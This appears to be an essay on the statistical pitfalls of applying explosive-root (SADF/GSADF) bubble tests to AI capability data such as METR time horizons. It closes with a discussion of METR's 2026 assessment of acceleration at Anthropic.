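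The choice of row can change the test result on real data. For 96 quarters of Australian house prices relative to income, the SADF was 1.23, just above the first threshold and below the other three. For New Zealand it was 4.62, which exceeds even the 1% critical value for the strongest drift (3.20). For the Nasdaq from 1973 to 2009 it was 2.56, enough to reject a random walk with negligible drift but not one with the strongest drift.

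Phillips and colleagues dismissed the strongest drift for the Nasdaq because it implied an average return of 100% per period, and they recommend negligible drift as the default. Strong drift fits the AI example better. The statistic depends on the size of the drift relative to the shocks, and that ratio is 1.25 in the AI example, so the last row is the closest match.

The default is risky even for share prices. Caravello, Psaradakis and Sola (2023), in *Rational Bubbles*, simulated share prices without bubbles, in which dividends grew by 0.1% a month with typical shocks of 1%. A 5% GSADF test with the usual critical values found explosive behavior in 9% of the 100-month series and 35% of the 1,600-month series. Longer samples make the problem worse because drift accumulates in proportion to time, while random shocks accumulate only in proportion to its square root. The drift is as large as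 the accumulated shocks after 100 months and four times as large after 1,600, which is still a smaller multiple than in the AI example.

With critical values that assume a dominant drift, the same test rejected too rarely, in 0.1% of the 100-month series, because the drift of share prices was too weak to match the assumption. AI data probably fit the assumption better. When Phillips and colleagues simulated a drift as large as the typical shock, the SADF's false positive rate with these critical values was 4.5% for 100 observations.

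A safer choice is to simulate critical values with the drift of the series itself. Caravello and colleagues estimate the average growth rate, generate artificial unit-root series with this drift, and take the threshold from those. On its own, this made the 5% GSADF test reject too rarely, with false positive rates of 1% to 3%. They therefore run the whole procedure on each artificial series as if it were the real one, measure how often the test rejects, and adjust the nominal level until the actual rate matches the intended one. With this second round of simulation, the false positive rates were between 3% and 7%.

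### How a single step can look explosive

Choosing the right drift does not prevent false positives if the drift changes. Sollis (2016), in *Fixed and Recursive Right-Tailed Dickey–Fuller Tests in the Presence of a Break*, found that they can occur in both the single-window test and the recursive tests.

AI progress may well have shifted in this way. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to about three and a half. The quarterly growth in the horizon's natural logarithm therefore rose from about 0.30 to about 0.59.

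In a simplified example of such a change, log capability rises by 0.25 a quarter for six quarters and then by 0.60 a quarter for six more, with no random shocks. The table shows the test's regression of each quarterly change on the previous quarter's level, with every window starting in the first quarter.

| Quarters of faster growth in the window | Estimated ρ | ADF statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.7 |
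| 2 | 1.18 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 4.8 |

Growth stepped up once and never depended on the level. But the slow quarters all came before the fast ones, when the level was lower, so the fitted line of growth against level slopes upward. After one quarter of faster growth, the statistic exceeds the usual SADF critical value of about 1.5. After six, it is also far above the critical values for strong drift.

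Without shocks, the test could still distinguish this step from real acceleration. If growth instead rose by the same amount every quarter, from 0.25 in the first to 0.60 in the twelfth, the statistic would be about 27, because the points would lie almost exactly on a line. With random shocks to each quarter's growth, the test can no longer distinguish the two, as these approximate averages show.

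| Typical shock per quarter | ADF statistic after one step | ADF statistic with steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

With shocks of 0.2, the step looks slightly more explosive than the acceleration. A high value is evidence that growth has become faster, but it can't show that growth is still speeding up. Epoch AI found that two straight lines predicted best on three of its four measures, so the single step is a serious possibility.

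The result also depends heavily on how many earlier changes the regression includes. Adding one to the example without shocks cuts the statistic from 4.8 to 0.9, because last quarter's growth now predicts this quarter's except when the step occurs. But adding earlier changes can remove true positives as well as false ones. Under steady acceleration, each quarter's growth equals the previous quarter's plus a constant, so the level has nothing left to explain.

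Leaving out the earlier changes can also make the test falsely detect explosive growth if the effects of a shock fade slowly, as they might after a research breakthrough that developers take years to exploit. Skrobotov reports Lui's 2019 finding that the SADF statistic grows without limit in such long-memory series, even when they are not explosive.

### Thirty quarters of imperfect measurements

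METR's time-horizon data go back to 2019, which gives about 30 quarterly observations. The usual rule sets a minimum window of about 10 quarters. The GSADF test would then cover 231 windows, but at most three of them could fit in the sample without overlapping.

A ten-quarter window ending in autumn 2026 begins in spring 2024 and includes the arrival of reasoning models later that year, so a test could not isolate any acceleration that began in late 2025. A shorter window would leave very few observations for each regression. Even with ten, the 5% threshold for one regression under strong drift is about 1.86 instead of 1.64, because the size of the shocks is uncertain.

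Monthly data doesn't solve the problem, because developers don't release a record-breaking model every month and analysts have to fill the gaps. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways: only the models that set a new record, only the main numbered releases of three developers, a daily series that carries the last record forward, and a daily series that draws straight lines between records. Its broad conclusions about acceleration were the same for all four.

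An explosive-root test would be more sensitive to the choice. Drawing straight lines between the quarterly values of the step example replaces each quarterly change with three identical monthly ones. This raises the ADF statistic from 4.8 to 9.1, although the extra observations contain no new information. Carrying the last record forward instead produces runs of zero growth followed by jumps.

Numbering the observations by release instead of by date is no better. If each new model is 0.25 above the last and the gap between releases shrinks from three months to six weeks, progress per year doubles but progress per release stays constant, so the test would not detect the acceleration.

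Keeping only the best models adds a bias, because some of them hold the record partly through lucky measurement errors. Suppose several equally capable models come out in a quarter, each measured with an independent error of typical size 0.3 in logs. The best of two will look 0.17 too good on average, and the best of eight 0.43. A rise from two releases a quarter to eight would therefore add 0.26 to the measured frontier, or about one quarter's normal progress.

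Measurement error can also hide acceleration. If a model's measured level is too high in one quarter, growth in the next quarter tends to look too low. High levels then go with slow growth, and the estimate of ρ falls. With independent errors of typical size 0.3, the average statistic in the step example drops from 4.8 to about 0.6. In the steadily accelerating series it drops from 27 to about 0.3. An error of that size puts the 95% range at a factor of 1.8 either way, much narrower than the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. (Errors that all models share, such as a wrong human time for a task they all attempt, partly cancel in the growth rates and do less harm.)

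Benchmark ceilings hide acceleration at the point where it would be easiest to see. If the true time horizon runs 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours but the tasks can't measure anything above 16 hours, the recorded growth falls to zero after the third model. Adding longer tasks helps, but it can also create a break in the data. If new tasks raised only the latest models' measured horizons by 30%, they would add a one-time jump of 0.26 to the natural log of the horizon.

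The test also needs the right scale, which is the logarithm for time horizons but the raw score for Epoch AI's mathematics index. The index estimates each model's ability from the questions the model answers correctly. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by a constant factor, so the index already behaves like a logarithm. Epoch AI set Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Taking the natural logarithm of these scores would turn equal gains, from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150, into gains of 0.074 and 0.069, so steady progress would look like a slowdown.

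### Where AI data suit the tests better than share prices

Some of the worst problems with these tests in finance disappear when they are applied to AI capability. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a new technology alone triggered the bubble test in at least 93% of samples. Those detections are false positives if the analyst is looking for speculation, but an analyst who wants to know whether technology is accelerating would count them as correct.

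A curved trend can cause a similar problem. Caravello and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and Yu, in which the GSADF rejected too often when a series switched from a random walk to a quadratic trend. If the logarithm of a series follows a quadratic trend, its growth rate rises by the same amount each period. Growth is then superexponential even though the root is not explosive, and whether growth is superexponential is the more important question for AI.

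Capability records also don't crash, because the best available AI model is never worse than the previous best unless a developer withdraws it. A simpler test than the GSADF may therefore be enough. Homm and Breitung proposed one for a single switch from a unit root to an explosive root that lasts until the end of the sample. Phillips and colleagues report that in Homm and Breitung's simulations, such tests did better at finding the switch in a complete sample, while the recursive tests did well at early detection. However, the basic version has no drift term, so it would misclassify a steadily rising series as explosive, because the later levels are above average and the changes are positive.

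The regression also matches the theory of self-improving AI more directly than it matches the theory of bubbles. If better AI speeds up AI research, growth should depend on the level of capability, and the estimated slope measures how strongly. A slope of 0.10 would mean that each unit of log capability, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in capability, adds 0.10 to quarterly growth. Ord classifies this as double-exponential growth.

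A positive slope still wouldn't identify AI as the cause, since developers have also spent more on computing power as capabilities have grown. Skrobotov describes co-explosiveness, a concept that could help. Two series are co-explosive if both have explosive roots but some combination of them does not. If log computing power and log capability were both explosive, but log capability minus a fixed multiple of log computing power were not, extra spending could explain the acceleration without any feedback from AI research. But feedback could also raise spending, just as a share bubble can raise the investment used to justify high share prices.

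Denser data exist inside AI companies and would help with some of these problems. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report drew on unpublished tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff use AI models. A company can also test a model during training, long before release, which avoids the problem of irregular release dates.

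More frequent measurement mainly reduces measurement error. If a company took 13 weekly measurements a quarter with independent errors, averaging them would cut the error from 0.3 to 0.08. The average statistic for the steadily accelerating series would then rise from about 0.3 to 2.7.

Sampling more often does not reduce the effect of real shocks to progress. Splitting each quarter into 13 weeks gives 13 times as many observations, but each week has only a thirteenth of the growth and a thirteenth of the shocks' variance. These changes cancel, so the ADF statistic stays about the same. To learn whether progress is accelerating despite such shocks, analysts need data covering a longer period.

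### A test that allows for one step

A defensible test would compare acceleration with the strongest ordinary explanation, which is faster growth after one step. The regression could be

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + δ · after(t) + θ · y(t−1) + error

where y is log capability, and after(t) is 0 before the step and 1 from then on. The null hypothesis is that θ is zero, so growth equals μ before the step and μ + δ after it. Acceleration would make θ positive.

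In the twelve-quarter example with shocks of 0.1, this regression correctly reduces the average statistic for the step series from 3.5 to about zero, but it also reduces the average for the steadily accelerating series from 3.7 to 1.8. The 5% critical value is about 1.8 if the analyst knows the date of the step, so the test would miss the acceleration about half the time. In practice, the critical value would be higher because the analyst has to estimate the date.

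With shocks of 0.2, the average for steady acceleration is only 0.9. If the same acceleration continued for 24 quarters, the average would reach about 2.5. By then capability would be doubling every two months, so the test is likely to confirm acceleration only when it is already obvious.

The analyst should fix the remaining choices before seeing the results. For time horizons, a reasonable series would be the logarithm of the best model's horizon at the end of each quarter, without interpolation. Whenever the tasks change, the analyst should retest old models on the new ones, so that the change does not look like progress. The analyst should also fix the number of lagged changes in the regression, preferably at zero, and account for measurement error in the simulations instead.

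The critical values would come from thousands of artificial series with one step and no acceleration. Each would have the same release dates, measurement errors and ceiling as the real data. The analyst would re-estimate the step's date in each series, because searching for the best date improves the fit by chance, and would then run the calibration that Caravello and colleagues recommend.

The false alarm rate should cover the whole monitoring period. For example, with a 5% rate over two years of quarterly tests, the highest of the eight statistics should have a 5% chance of crossing the threshold when there is no explosive root. When Caravello and colleagues tested random walks of 100 observations with the usual 5% threshold at each date, 71% of the series had at least one false signal. Counting only signals that lasted at least six periods reduced the share to 14%. A 30-quarter series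 has fewer dates to test, so its rate would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Allowing for one step may not be enough. *Spurious rejections by Perron tests* (Kim, Leybourne and Newbold, 1999) examined unit root tests that allow for one break when the series has a second one, or when the analyst puts the break in the wrong place. These tests falsely rejected a unit root for a wider range of true break dates than tests that ignored breaks. The paper studied tests against stationarity instead of explosiveness, so the problem may be larger or smaller here. But AI progress has at least two plausible steps, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and the faster progress since late 2025. The analyst could allow for both, but a model with a few more steps would fit almost any smooth acceleration.

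### METR's internal assessment at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR instead compared average rates of progress and looked inside the company for the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

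METR's overall estimate of a doubling in speed drew on one benchmark measurement, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the method mattered at least as much as sampling error. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

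A ratio of two average rates describes a step in the rate rather than an explosive root. A 1.9-fold step with six quarters on either side and no random shocks would give an ADF statistic of 5.0, so the standard test would indicate explosive growth in data that METR describes with two constant rates. Only about four quarters had passed since October 2025, too few to show whether the faster rate was itself rising.

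METR provides evidence on causes, which no test of a single series could do. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so an analyst who dated a break to that autumn could not assume it marked the start of self-improvement.

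A weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't check it. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Access to the internal evidence also left some questions open. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

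Another year of the same measurements would be a simple test of whether the acceleration is continuing. If the rate of progress rose in a single step, it should stay at about 1.9 times the old rate. A second-year estimate that was independent of the first and equally precise would have to reach about 2.75 times the old rate to differ significantly from the first at the 5% level.
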